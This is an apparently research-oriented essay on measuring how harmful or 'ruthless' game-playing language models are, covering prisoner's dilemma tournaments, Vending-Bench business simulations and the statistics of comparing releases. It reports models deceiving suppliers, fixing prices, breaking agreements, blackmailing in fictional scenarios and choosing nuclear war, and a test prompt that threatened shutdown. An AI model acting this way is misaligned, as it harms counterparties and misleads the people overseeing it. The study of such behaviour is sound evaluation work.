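The best-known claim about whole families comes from seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered a Google model and an OpenAI model alongside ten classic strategies, including Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Most tournaments began with two copies of each of the 12 players, and every copy played every other, for 276 matches. High scorers then gained copies, low scorers lost them, and the new population played again, for five phases in all.

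Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, and the models were told this chance in the prompt. They made 31,949 moves and explained each one in writing.

The "basic" pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the "advanced" pair was GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude 3 Haiku played only in the last tournament. The table shows the share of moves on which each company's model cooperated.

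| Tournament | Gemini | OpenAI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic pair, 10% chance of ending | 63.1% | 80.9% | 17.8 |
| Basic pair, 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | 32.9 |
| Advanced pair, 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2.4 |
| Advanced pair, 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 10.3 |
| Advanced pair, 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 93.5 |
| Advanced pair, 10%, random player added in each phase | 84.4% | 87.3% | 2.9 |
| Advanced pair with Claude, 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 3.2 |

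Payne and Alloui-Cros call the Gemini models strategically ruthless, OpenAI's models highly cooperative and Claude the most forgiving. Gemini cooperated less than its OpenAI rival in all seven tournaments, so the direction of the difference supports these labels.

The size of the difference did not carry over. With a 10% chance of ending, the gap fell from 17.8 points for the basic pair to 2.4 for the advanced pair, because Gemini's cooperation rate rose by 22 points between releases. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated more than GPT-3.5 Turbo had in the corresponding tournament, so at that setting the order of the companies depends on which releases we compare.

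Each tournament ran only once. If every move were independent, the 2.4-point gap would have a standard error of about 1 point. But moves within a match depend on each other, so the true standard error could be nearer 3 points. The two other tournaments with a 10% chance of ending produced similar gaps, which suggests a small real difference between the advanced models.

### When defection pays

The strongest evidence of ruthlessness is Gemini's 2.2% cooperation rate when matches were likely to end after one round. The payoffs explain why that tournament is special. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever, and let d be the chance of another round. Ignoring the tournament's limit of 30 rounds, the expected totals are:

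always cooperate: 3 ÷ (1 − d)

always defect: 5 + d ÷ (1 − d)

Cooperation earns more than defection only if d, the chance that the game continues, is above 0.5. With a 10% chance of ending, d is 0.9, and cooperation earns 30 points while defection earns 14. With a 25% chance of ending, cooperation earns 12 and defection earns 8. With a 75% chance, cooperation earns 4 and defection earns 5.3.

Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped cooperating where betrayal became advantageous. This fits the definition of ruthlessness as a tendency to choose harmful moves when they bring an advantage, but it also shows that the model understood the game. GPT-4o mini never defected first in that tournament and had died out by the third phase, after only 194 moves.

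But the basic pair never played with a 75% chance of the game ending, so the most striking difference between Google and OpenAI comes from one release of each in one tournament. Nobody knows whether Gemini 1.5 Flash would have done the same.

Claude's reputation for forgiveness rests on even less evidence. After an opponent had exploited it, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated on the next move 63% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. The differences are large but come from one Claude release in one tournament, and Claude's overall cooperation rate was almost the same as GPT-4o mini's.

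The press reported these results as facts about brands. 404 Media's *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say* doesn't name the version of any model.

### Do the nuclear crisis games confirm it?

Payne sees parallels between these tournaments and the later nuclear crisis games, and two results give this some support. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, which fits the Gemini family's reputation for ruthlessness. GPT-5.2's restraint in crises without a deadline resembles GPT-4o mini's cooperation in long matches.

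Other results suggest that the order does not carry over. When the end of the game was near, GPT-4o mini cooperated more, while GPT-5.2 escalated. Claude went from being the most forgiving player to the one that most often reached the tactical nuclear level, which it did in 12 of its 14 appearances.

It is also unclear whether the overall order carries over. If we rank the 2025 models by how rarely they forgave, Gemini is the harshest, followed by OpenAI's model and then Claude. Kendall's tau between that order and the order in the crisis games is −0.33 if we count appearances at the tactical nuclear level, −1 at the level of threats to destroy cities, and 0.33 at all-out war. With only 14 appearances per model, none of these values is firm.

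Even a perfect match between the two rankings would be hard to interpret, because both the game and the models changed. Only Google's entry stayed in the same product tier. OpenAI's went from a small "mini" model to the full GPT-5.2, and Anthropic's went from Haiku, its smallest line, to the mid-sized Sonnet. Running the newer models through the 2025 tournaments would separate the effect of the new release from that of the game.

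Other prisoner's dilemmas from 2026 give conflicting evidence. In Cobben and colleagues' stories, Gemini 3 Flash did worst, GPT-5.2 came next and Claude Opus 4.5 did best, which repeats the 2025 order. In Han and colleagues' interrogation game, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more than the OpenAI and Anthropic models at every penalty size.

Han and colleagues also tested two releases of Gemini Flash-Lite under the same conditions. With the selfish persona, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the least cooperative of the six models, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was the third most cooperative.

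### Larger models in the same series

*LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a short forum post, describes a round-robin in which more than 100 models played about 10,000 repeated games. Smaller models tended to defect more than larger models of the same series. The correlation between defecting and winning was weak to moderate, below 0.5.

With 100 models there are 4,950 pairs, so each pair met about twice and each model played roughly 200 games. Two games give little evidence about any one pair, but the total for each model could be enough to reveal a broad trend with model size.

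If smaller models do tend to be more ruthless, comparing one company's small model with another's large one will make the first company look worse. A company could also seem to have reformed its models when it had only released a bigger one.

The trend may depend on how the game is worded, though. Llama-3-8B defected far more than the larger models in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's standard prisoner's dilemma, but not when they disguised the game. Size may partly affect how a model responds to a familiar textbook problem.

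### One business game, many releases

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has the closest thing to a long-running record of harmful play. In its game Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email one another. The models can lie to suppliers, ignore refund requests or agree with rivals to keep prices high.

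Anthropic's releases in 2026 show how quickly the results can change:

| Claude release | Month of report | Price-fixing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | May | Yes, but less often | None found |
| Fable 5 | June | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5 | July | Yes, in all six Arena games | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | September | None | Yes |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused to collude on ethical grounds. An Inc. newsletter quoted the company as saying that Opus 4.6 then took concerning actions more often than the models before it. Opus 4.8 seemed to reverse the trend, but 12 days later Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported a partial return to the old behaviour.

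Part of the evidence for that return is a direct comparison of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in a separate set of business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 10% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, so it had more opportunities to collude. Even allowing for that, it sent emails about coordinating prices at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate.

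Differences in competence make the versions harder to compare, as they did in MACHIAVELLI. Opus 4.8 lost about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and often left its machine mostly empty. A model that runs a business this badly may also miss profitable ways to cheat. But poor play can't be the whole explanation, because Fable 5 also earned less than Opus 4.7 and still lied and colluded.

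OpenAI's models changed as well. GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude, but its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed the first cartel in its series of Arena games. It suggested a minimum drink price of $2.15, then charged $2.14 once its rivals had agreed. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in that series, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Moonshot's Kimi K3 one. By September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that none of the three new models colluded, although all three deceived suppliers.

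Claude behaved worse than its OpenAI rival in two successive Arena line-ups, but in the third neither colluded. This is some evidence of a difference between the companies that outlasts a single release, but the different opponents in each line-up weaken it. In the Arena games with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude but never issued one, so whether it fixed prices depended on who else was playing. Opus 5.5 did not fix prices, perhaps partly because neither of its rivals invited it to join a cartel.

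The game in which each model runs its machine alone avoids this problem, but it ranks models by money. The leaderboard for Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists GPT-6 Astra's balance as $15,515, with a margin of $1,074. There is no comparable score for harm. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers regard the game as a source of observations, not a firm basis for comparing how trustworthy models are.

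### What the companies' own reports add

Some of these results also appear in system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 has a section on Andon Labs' tests. The Mythos Preview card also reports on the Arena, and a summary page called *Andon Labs* quotes the prompt, which threatened to shut down the less profitable agents. A threat like that is part of the setting, so releases can be compared only if every test includes the same threat.

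Anthropic's system cards don't always rank its models in the same order as the game results. In its card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model and Opus 4.8 as similar to it. In the game, however, Andon Labs found deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in Mythos Preview and none in Opus 4.8.

The disagreement over Opus 5 was sharper. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models and rated it less risky than Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Five days later, Andon Labs published the 11 broken agreements. Both findings can be correct, because Anthropic's audit covers many situations and the Arena covers one, but they support opposite conclusions about whether the new release was an improvement.

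### How much does the company's name tell us?

No study of games has tested enough releases from enough companies to answer this, but a study of other harmful behaviour has. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave models fictional scenarios in which they could blackmail someone or leak information, and each model made 100 decisions. The researchers adjusted each model's safety rank for its scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and measured how much of the remaining variation lay between companies.

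Differences between companies accounted for 51% of the variation among 33 models from seven companies. Any division of 33 models into seven groups would account for some variation by chance, and correcting for this lowers the share to 34%. Leaving out one company at a time gives corrected shares from 27% to 39%. Knowing which company made one of these models therefore provides some information about it, but most of the variation is among models from the same company.

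Among Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the more capable ones tended to behave better in these scenarios, while among those of Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen, they tended to behave worse. Each trend rests on only four to eight models, so some could easily reverse with one more release.

In the same study, Wang and colleagues found a wide gap between two OpenAI models on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks that take several steps. The safety score runs from 0 to 1 and falls as the model completes more of the harmful work. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.77 and its GPT-4o mini scored 0.31. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.62, so OpenAI ranks as safer than Google if the comparison uses o3-mini and less safe if it uses GPT-4o mini. o3-mini is a later model that reasons before it answers, while GPT-4o mini is an earlier general model, and it isn't clear from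 the scores which difference matters more.

### When the test changes between releases

Testers usually measure successive releases months apart. In that time, the software that runs the models or the language model that judges the harm may change. A difference between two scores can then come from changes in the test instead of differences between the models.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found a clear example outside games. They trained several versions of one open model, Qwen3-32B, and measured how often each committed murder or smuggled out data in simulated scenarios. In one comparison, the rates of two versions differed by 0.083, or 8.3 percentage points. When the researchers measured both in the same session, the gap was 0.002. If the comparison used their usual 600 trials per version, the standard error of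 the gap was at most 3 points, so ordinary sampling noise is an unlikely explanation for the whole of the original difference.

The judge can also change the order. An earlier judge, GPT-4.1, flagged about twice as many murders as it should have, and the size of the error differed between the versions being ranked.

It is best to measure all the models in one session. If that isn't possible, de la Fuente and Conmy recommend including the same unmodified base model in every session and checking that its score stays consistent. Suppose an old release scores 33% in January and a new one scores 41% in June, while the base model goes from 30% to 36%. The new release looks 8 points more harmful, but the base model's score also rose by 6 points. Subtracting that rise leaves a difference of 2 points, assuming the drift affected every model equally. It is safer to find out why the base model's score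 changed and then repeat the test.

### Models that nobody can test again

Researchers can test two releases together only while both are available. Companies keep the weights of most leading models (the numbers, set in training, that determine a model's behaviour) private, so outsiders can't run one of these models once its company withdraws it. A researcher who doubts an old result can then reanalyse the records but can't run another game. Payne and Alloui-Cros published their code and a record of every move, so others can at least score the same games differently.

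Open models are easier to preserve because anyone can keep a copy of the weights, so they make good reference models for comparisons over several years.

Even a model that is still on sale may have changed since it was tested. Payne and Alloui-Cros identify their Anthropic model as "claude-3-haiku-20240307", which includes a release date, but their OpenAI model only as "gpt-4o-mini". A company can redirect an undated name to a newer version without telling the tester. The service used to reach a model can also affect which version is tested. Wang and colleagues reached their newer models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various providers, and did not specify the provider or exact version.

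A report on harmful play therefore needs to record:

- the full version name of every model, including any date, and the dates of the runs
- the provider that ran the model, and any service that passed the requests on
- the temperature and the level of reasoning effort, including any settings left at their defaults
- the exact version of any language model that acted as an opponent or judged the harm
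- the complete prompts and every move, so that others can rescore the games after the models have gone

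## How many games does it take to tell two models apart?

Even if a tester fixes the model versions, the wording, the opponents and the scoring rule, two models can swap ranks by chance. Playing more games makes that less likely, and a standard formula gives the number of games to plan for.

### From a gap to a sample size

Take a score that is a rate, such as the share of promises a model breaks. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two models' true rates, and n the number of independent decisions the tester needs from each model:

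n = (z for the error level + z for power)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

- *p₁(1 − p₁)* is the variance of a single yes-or-no decision. It is largest when a model betrays half the time and close to zero when it almost always or almost never does. The formula adds the two models' variances because chance affects both measured rates.
- *p₁ − p₂* is the gap the tester wants to detect. Because it is squared, a gap half as wide takes about four times as many decisions.
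- *z for the error level* sets the risk of a false alarm. The usual value is 1.96. If two models were equally ruthless, their measured rates would differ by more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time.
- *z for power* sets the chance of noticing a real gap. A value of 0.84 gives 80%.

The two z values are added because the measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors in 80% of studies. This requires the true gap to be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.80 in total. Squaring 2.80 gives about 7.85.

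In the Diplomacy experiments on broken promises, Duffy and colleagues report average betrayal rates of 51.2% for Kimi-K2 and 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. (Combining Gemini's rates for the four kinds of promise gave a slightly lower figure, 34.2%.) If those were the true rates, the calculation would be

n = 7.85 × (0.250 + 0.228) ÷ 0.16² ≈ 147

So 147 independent promises from each model would be enough. If a model made 20 promises per game, that would take seven or eight games. The study had eight per model, but promises made in the same game aren't independent.

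### Counting decisions or counting games

An early move in a game can affect every later one, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so 20 decisions from one game contain less information than 20 from different games. The *within-game correlation* measures how much more alike two decisions are when they come from the same game. At 0 they are no more alike than decisions from different games, and at 1 all decisions in a game are the same.

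With m decisions per game, the tester has to multiply n by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × within-game correlation

With 20 decisions a game and a correlation of 0.1, both invented for illustration, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 147 decisions become about 425, or 21 games per model. The number of games depends heavily on the correlation:

| Within-game correlation | Design effect | Decisions per model | Games per model |
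|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 147 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 425 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 980 | 49 |
| 0.9 | 18.1 | 2,650 | 133 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 2,930 | 147 |

At a correlation of 0.1, a study with eight games would detect the 16-point gap only about 40% of the time. The measured gap would have to reach 18 points to be significant, so any significant result would overstate the true gap.

Few studies report this correlation. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, measured a related correlation between agents in the same run. Eight copies of a Qwen model talked for 30 rounds and answered a short personality questionnaire before and after. Across four sets of runs, the correlation between the changes in their answers ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. At 0.13, eight agents provide about as much information as four independent ones. The questionnaire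 didn't measure harm, and correlations in games can be far higher. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's prisoner's dilemma, the wide spread of Qwen2.5-32B's runs with private reasoning implies a correlation of roughly 0.9, so 50 rounds provided hardly more information than one.

The correlation also differs between models. In Han and colleagues' interrogation game, Claude usually mixed its moves within a game, while Qwen and Grok often cooperated throughout or defected throughout. The same number of games would therefore give a more precise average for Claude.

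Longer games are a poor substitute for more games. With a correlation of 0.1, raising the decisions per game from 20 to 100 cuts the requirement only from 21 games to 16, and no length brings it below 15. Longer games can also change what the score measures. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five identical models announce their moves before playing, and counted how often the final move differed from the announcement. In a public goods game, the rates were:

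| Model | First round | Average of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 25.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 87.6% |

The order reverses completely (tau = −1), mainly because Claude and GPT-5.2 soon began doing what they announced and Llama didn't. A hundred games of one round and ten games of ten rounds both give a hundred decisions per player, but they would rank the models differently.

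The simplest way to avoid the correlation problem is to treat each game as one observation. The tester calculates a betrayal rate for every game and finds the standard deviation of those rates, s, for each model. Then

games per model = 7.85 × (s₁² + s₂²) ÷ gap²

In the Diplomacy example, standard deviations of 19 and 18 points would again give 21 games. A short pilot can provide both standard deviations, and the calculation does not require a correlation.

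Some games need far fewer repeats. *M3-Bench* (2026) scores social behaviour in games that mix cooperation and conflict, and uses 50 games for each pairing of a model and an opponent. It reports that the standard errors of its behavioural rates fell below 1 point after about 30 games. That implies a standard deviation between games of at most 5.5 points, so about 19 games would be enough to separate two models 5 points apart, compared with about 227 for the invented Diplomacy values.

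Han and colleagues calculated the margin of error with a *bootstrap* on whole games. A program draws games at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until it has the same number of games, then recalculates the score. It does this 1,500 times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. Drawing individual moves instead would treat moves from the same game as independent and make the interval too narrow.

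Even whole games are not always independent. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) counts each game as one observation only when the agents have no memory of earlier games. When they do, it counts the whole series of linked games as one observation. Some of the study's conditions had only five observations, and bootstrap intervals from so few tend to be too narrow.

### Rare harms and clean records

For harms as rare as a nuclear strike, the gaps between models' rates are tiny in absolute terms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that telling a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes about 4,670 independent trials per model, and the formula above gives the same result. Telling 0.1% from 0.05% would take about 47,000.

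Duffy and colleagues paid between $15 and $250 per model for 20 games of Diplomacy in 2025. If each game counted as one trial, 4,670 games at those prices would cost between $3,500 and $58,000 per model. Tests made of separate prompts are cheaper to run but are also too small. The eight public test suites that Kaur examined have 250 to 2,100 prompts each and a 15% to 59% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

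Often a model does no harm at all in a test. Its true rate may still be above zero, but it is unlikely to be high. If there are no harms in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

No harms in 520 trials puts the limit at 0.57%, and none in 2,100 puts it at 0.14%.

Here too, the answer depends on what counts as a trial. Claude Opus 4.6 kept its word in all 1,000 decisions in one of Shi and colleagues' games. If those decisions were independent, the 95% upper limit on its rate of broken commitments would be 0.3%. But they came from only 20 games, and if each game counts as one trial, up to 14% of games could contain a broken commitment.

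The record also comes from a game in which players gained nothing by breaking their word. Each player chose an effort from 0 to 5 and received three times the group's lowest effort minus twice their own. Claude's groups always chose 5, and a player who dropped to 4 would have earned 4 instead of 5. In another game, where one player had to volunteer and the others could free-ride, the same model broke 61.9% of its commitments.

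Putting an upper limit on one model's harm rate takes far fewer games than comparing two models. A model with a true harm rate of 1% would have less than a 5% chance of playing 299 games without a harm, so 299 harmless games are decent evidence that a model's rate is below 1%. Telling a model with a 1% rate from one with a 0.5% rate takes over 15 times as many games from each model. Suppose model A has no harms in 300 games and model B has three. A's rate is probably below 1%, but the result barely supports ranking B as more harmful, because two equally harmful models would produce a split at least this uneven 25% of the time (Fisher's exact test). B would need six harms to bring that figure below 5%.

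Kaur also measures how much a test that finds no harms should change a tester's beliefs about a model's harm rate. Suppose the tester is unsure whether the rate is 1% or 0.5%. Finding no harms in 520 trials shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

Reports often don't make clear what they are counting. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur uses as an example, reports four failures among 328 prompts, but the testers sampled five answers to each prompt. The card doesn't give the number of harmful answers, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive one. A study of games should publish both the number of games that contained a betrayal and the total number of betrayals.

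### Ranking many models at once

All these sample sizes assume a single comparison between two models chosen in advance. Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally ruthless and the tester checked every pair at the 5% level, an average of 2.25 pairs would appear to differ by chance.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the error level by the number of comparisons. For 45 pairs, 5% becomes 0.11%, and the z for the error level rises from 1.96 to 3.26. The number of games then rises by a factor of

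(3.26 + 0.84)² ÷ (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 2.1

In the Diplomacy example, the number of games required per model rises from 21 to about 46. The comparison of Kimi-K2 with Gemini also needs a correction, because they had the highest and lowest rates of the four models. Correcting for the six possible pairs raises the requirement to about 33 games.

The correction makes it harder to tell models apart, but the narrow gaps between neighbouring models are a bigger problem. The next table uses invented values of 20 decisions per game and a correlation of 0.1.

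| True rates | Gap | Games per model, one pair | Games per model, 45 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 14 | 29 |
| 55% and 45% | 10 points | 56 | 121 |
| 52.5% and 47.5% | 5 points | 227 | 487 |
| 51% and 49% | 2 points | 1,420 | 3,050 |

Real models can be this close. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion to *When Agents Lie*, found that most models broke public promises in one-round games at rates between 54% and 68%. Ten models spaced evenly over that range would be 1.6 points apart, and separating one pair of neighbours would take over 2,000 games per model. Most testers therefore can't run enough games to rank similar models completely, but they can realistically group them into tiers, in which the model at 68% ranks above the one at 54% and those in between share a place.

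Another approach is to keep playing until the ranking stops changing. *M3-Bench* compared its rankings after 30 and 50 games and found a Kendall's tau above 0.95. But the first 30 games are part of the 50, and this overlap would produce a tau of about 0.56 on average even if the models were identical. The reported tau is well above that, so the order probably isn't just noise, but comparing the first 25 games with the last 25 would have been a better test.

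### A ranking that states its own uncertainty

A statistician can estimate all the models' positions together instead of testing every pair separately. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) does this for a game based on the television show *Survivor*. In each game, seven models talk in private, make speeches and vote one player out in each of five rounds. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. Murphy collected 999 games among 49 models. Any two models met in only about 18 games on average, too few to rank all the models from direct meetings alone.

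Murphy used the *Plackett–Luce model*, which gives every player a positive number called its skill. A player's chance of winning is its skill divided by the total skill of everyone in the game. For example, a player with skill 3 facing six players with skill 1 wins a third of the time (3 ÷ 9). *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) compares the full version of the model to drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. Each ball stands for a player, the first drawn takes first place and the next takes second, and stronger players are more likely to be drawn early. With only two players, the model becomes the Bradley–Terry model, the basis of the Elo ratings used in chess.

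The calculation starts from a broad range of possible skills and uses the game results to narrow it. It produces a large collection of lists that fit the results, each with one skill value for each model. The share of lists in which A's skill exceeds B's is the probability that A belongs above B. Ranking the models within each list would also give a range of plausible ranks for each model.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with an average skill of 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-codex with 2.86. The probability that GPT-5.5 is stronger than GPT-5.2 is 99.8%. The probability that GPT-5.2 is stronger than GPT-5.3-codex is only 66%, so the order of those two is uncertain.

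These rankings measure winning rather than harm. A player who betrays allies may survive longer but then lose the final vote, because the players it betrayed are on the jury. To rank harm with the same mathematics, a tester could record which player first broke an agreement in each game instead of which player won.

The true uncertainty is larger than the published intervals suggest, because they rely on the Plackett–Luce model, which assumes that a player's skill is the same whoever else is in the game. In Murphy's data, jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own company (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8), so a player's chances depend partly on who else is in the game. Murphy acknowledges that the scores ignore such effects.

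### Thirty games among eleven models

Much smaller tournaments also attract attention. In *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*, Liang (2026) had 11 models play 30 games of a battle royale, a shooting game in which the last survivor wins. The table gives each model's wins and an exact 95% interval for the share of games it would win in the long run.

| Model | Wins | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
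| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13 | 43% | 25% to 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 17% | 6% to 35% |
| GPT 5.4 | 2 | 7% | 1% to 22% |
| Each of three models with no wins | 0 | 0% | 0% to 12% |

If all the models were equally good, each would win 9% of games. Grok is clearly better than average, but little else in the ranking is certain. A model of average strength has a 6% chance of winning none of its 30 games, so the three winless models may not be especially weak. Even Grok's lead over Claude is uncertain. Grok won 13 games and Claude won 5, but two equally strong models would split 18 wins at least that unevenly about 10% of the time.

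The real uncertainty is larger still, because each model kept notes on strategy and on its own character, edited them between games and read them before the next one. By the rule in *Trust Between AI Agents*, the 30 games form a single linked series. In another series of 30, the models could have written different notes and developed different habits.

Wins are again a poor guide to violence. GPT 5.4 killed the most opponents, 38 in all, but won only twice.

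### Getting more from each game

Some of the variation between games comes from the game itself, such as a bad starting position or a hostile neighbour. A *paired design* gives both models the same circumstances and compares their results game by game, so this variation largely cancels out. If the paired results have a correlation of r, the number of games needed falls to (1 − r) times the original. With r = 0.5, the Diplomacy example needs 11 games instead of 21.

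Testers can give both models the same map, starting position, opponents and any dice rolls. Using the same random seed to generate both models' text helps much less, because the seed doesn't make chance affect two different models in the same way. Matching seeds makes more sense when comparing one model with itself under different conditions. Han and colleagues did this by repeating each game at all ten penalty sizes with the same personas and requested seeds, which gave 200 matched sets per model.

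Duffy and colleagues also reduced the variation by always having the tested model play France against the same opponents, but this limits the comparison to France. Having each model play all seven powers equally often would remove that limit but would require more games.

Duffy and colleagues also developed a method called Critical State Analysis. A program saves the game at an important moment, and the model replays that phase 30 to 120 times. On average, a replay uses about one-eightieth as much text as a full game. Replays from the same saved position don't affect one another, so the design effect disappears, and 147 replays with one promise each would be enough under the original formula. These replays would use about as much text as two full games, compared with 21 under the earlier assumptions. Duffy and colleagues used the method to study prompts and persuasion, but it would suit betrayal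 too.

The drawback is that the result applies only to the chosen moment. Kimi-K2 might betray an ally more often than Gemini in one position and less often in another, and more replays of the first position wouldn't show this. Replays also leave out how a model reaches a tempting position. To draw conclusions about whole games, a tester needs many different moments, and the number of moments rather than the number of replays then limits the precision.

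## How many wordings and settings are needed before ruthlessness counts as a trait?

Replaying one moment of a game gives a precise result for that moment only, and playing many games with one prompt gives a precise result for that prompt only. A thousand games can show which of two models betrays more often with that prompt, but not which would betray more often if the same instructions were worded differently, because all thousand games share whatever effect the original wording has on each model.

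### What more games can and can't fix

With run noise added to the earlier breakdown, the score from one game has five parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + wording effect + model-by-wording interaction + run noise

The wording effect can't change the models' ranking as long as every model plays with the same set of wordings, because the effect is then the same for all of them.

Run noise varies from game to game, so it averages out over many games. More games do not average out the interaction between model and wording, because it is fixed for each pairing. If a prompt raises A's betrayal rate by 15 points more than B's, that difference will remain after 1,000 games with the same prompt. Only testing more wordings can average it out, because some will raise A's rate more and others will raise B's more.

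### The generalizability coefficient

In 1972, the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues published generalizability theory, a method for measurements that depend on how the experimenter chose to measure. Applied to models and wordings, its main formula is

coefficient = model variance ÷ (model variance + interaction variance ÷ number of wordings + noise variance ÷ total games per model)

A variance is the square of a standard deviation. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how strongly the models' scores would correlate with their scores in a second study of the same size that used new wordings. The conventional minimum is 0.80.

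Here is an example with invented variances. The model variance is 0.010, so models typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points. The interaction variance is 0.020, which corresponds to about 14 points. The noise variance is 0.20, the variance of a single betray-or-not result when a model betrays in about 28% of games.

| Wordings | Total games per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.33 |
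| 1 | unlimited | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.82 |
| 22 | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 140 | 0.80 |
| 88 | 88 | 0.80 |

With one wording, the coefficient stays at or below 0.33 however many games the models play. Spreading 1,000 games over ten wordings raises it to 0.82. Using a new wording for every game reaches 0.80 with the fewest games, 88. But a tester needs at least two games per wording to tell how much of the disagreement was interaction and how much was noise.

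Even when the coefficient is high, two studies can rank some pairs of models in opposite orders. If the scores follow a bell curve, a coefficient of 0.33 means that two studies would rank about 61% of pairs in the same order (Kendall's tau of about 0.21). At 0.90, they would rank about 86% in the same order (tau 0.71), and the remaining pairs would mostly be models with similar scores.

The coefficient also depends on which models are in the study. Adding one much more aggressive model to a group of similar ones will raise the coefficient without making the similar ones any easier to rank. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows the same effect with questions instead of models, by counting the brands that models recommend. With five runs per question, reliability was 0.96 for telling 250 different questions apart but only 0.27 for telling apart five versions of one question. (Żatuchin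 is affiliated with a company whose product uses the method.)

### The chance that two models swap

The same interaction variance gives the chance that a new wording reverses a particular pair. Each model has its own interaction term, so the gap between two models varies from wording to wording with a variance of 2 × 0.020 = 0.040, which is a standard deviation of 20 points. If the true average gap is 10 points, a swap needs the gap to fall by more than half a standard deviation. On a bell curve, that happens 31% of the time:

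chance of a swap = share of the bell curve below −gap ÷ √(2 × interaction variance)

This is the chance with unlimited games, so it excludes random variation between runs. The chance is 16% when the true gap is 20 points, and it drops below 5% only when the gap reaches 33 points. Averaging over ten wordings lowers the chance for a 10-point gap to about 6%.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that Mizrahi and colleagues found pairs of paraphrases that ranked models in negatively correlated orders on 15 of 25 tests of ability. A search through many pairs will turn up the worst one, so this doesn't mean most rewordings reverse the order.

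The formula also assumes that all models are equally sensitive to wording. If one model is much more sensitive than the others, most of the swaps will involve that model.

### Personas, situations and opponents

Each kind of setting can have its own interaction with the models, so the formula needs a term for each:

coefficient = model variance ÷ (model variance + wording interaction ÷ wordings + persona interaction ÷ personas + situation interaction ÷ situations + opponent interaction ÷ opponents + noise ÷ total games per model)

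The full version also has terms for combinations, such as a model that reacts to one persona only in one situation.

If the tester never varies one kind of setting, this limits the coefficient however much the others vary. Suppose situations also have an interaction variance of 0.020. Then 22 wordings of a single crisis give a coefficient of 0.32 instead of 0.90. Twenty different crises, each with its own wording, give 0.82 with the same 1,000 games. The tester doesn't have to try all 400 combinations of 20 crises and 20 wordings, as long as every model plays the same 20 pairs.

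### When to average over a setting

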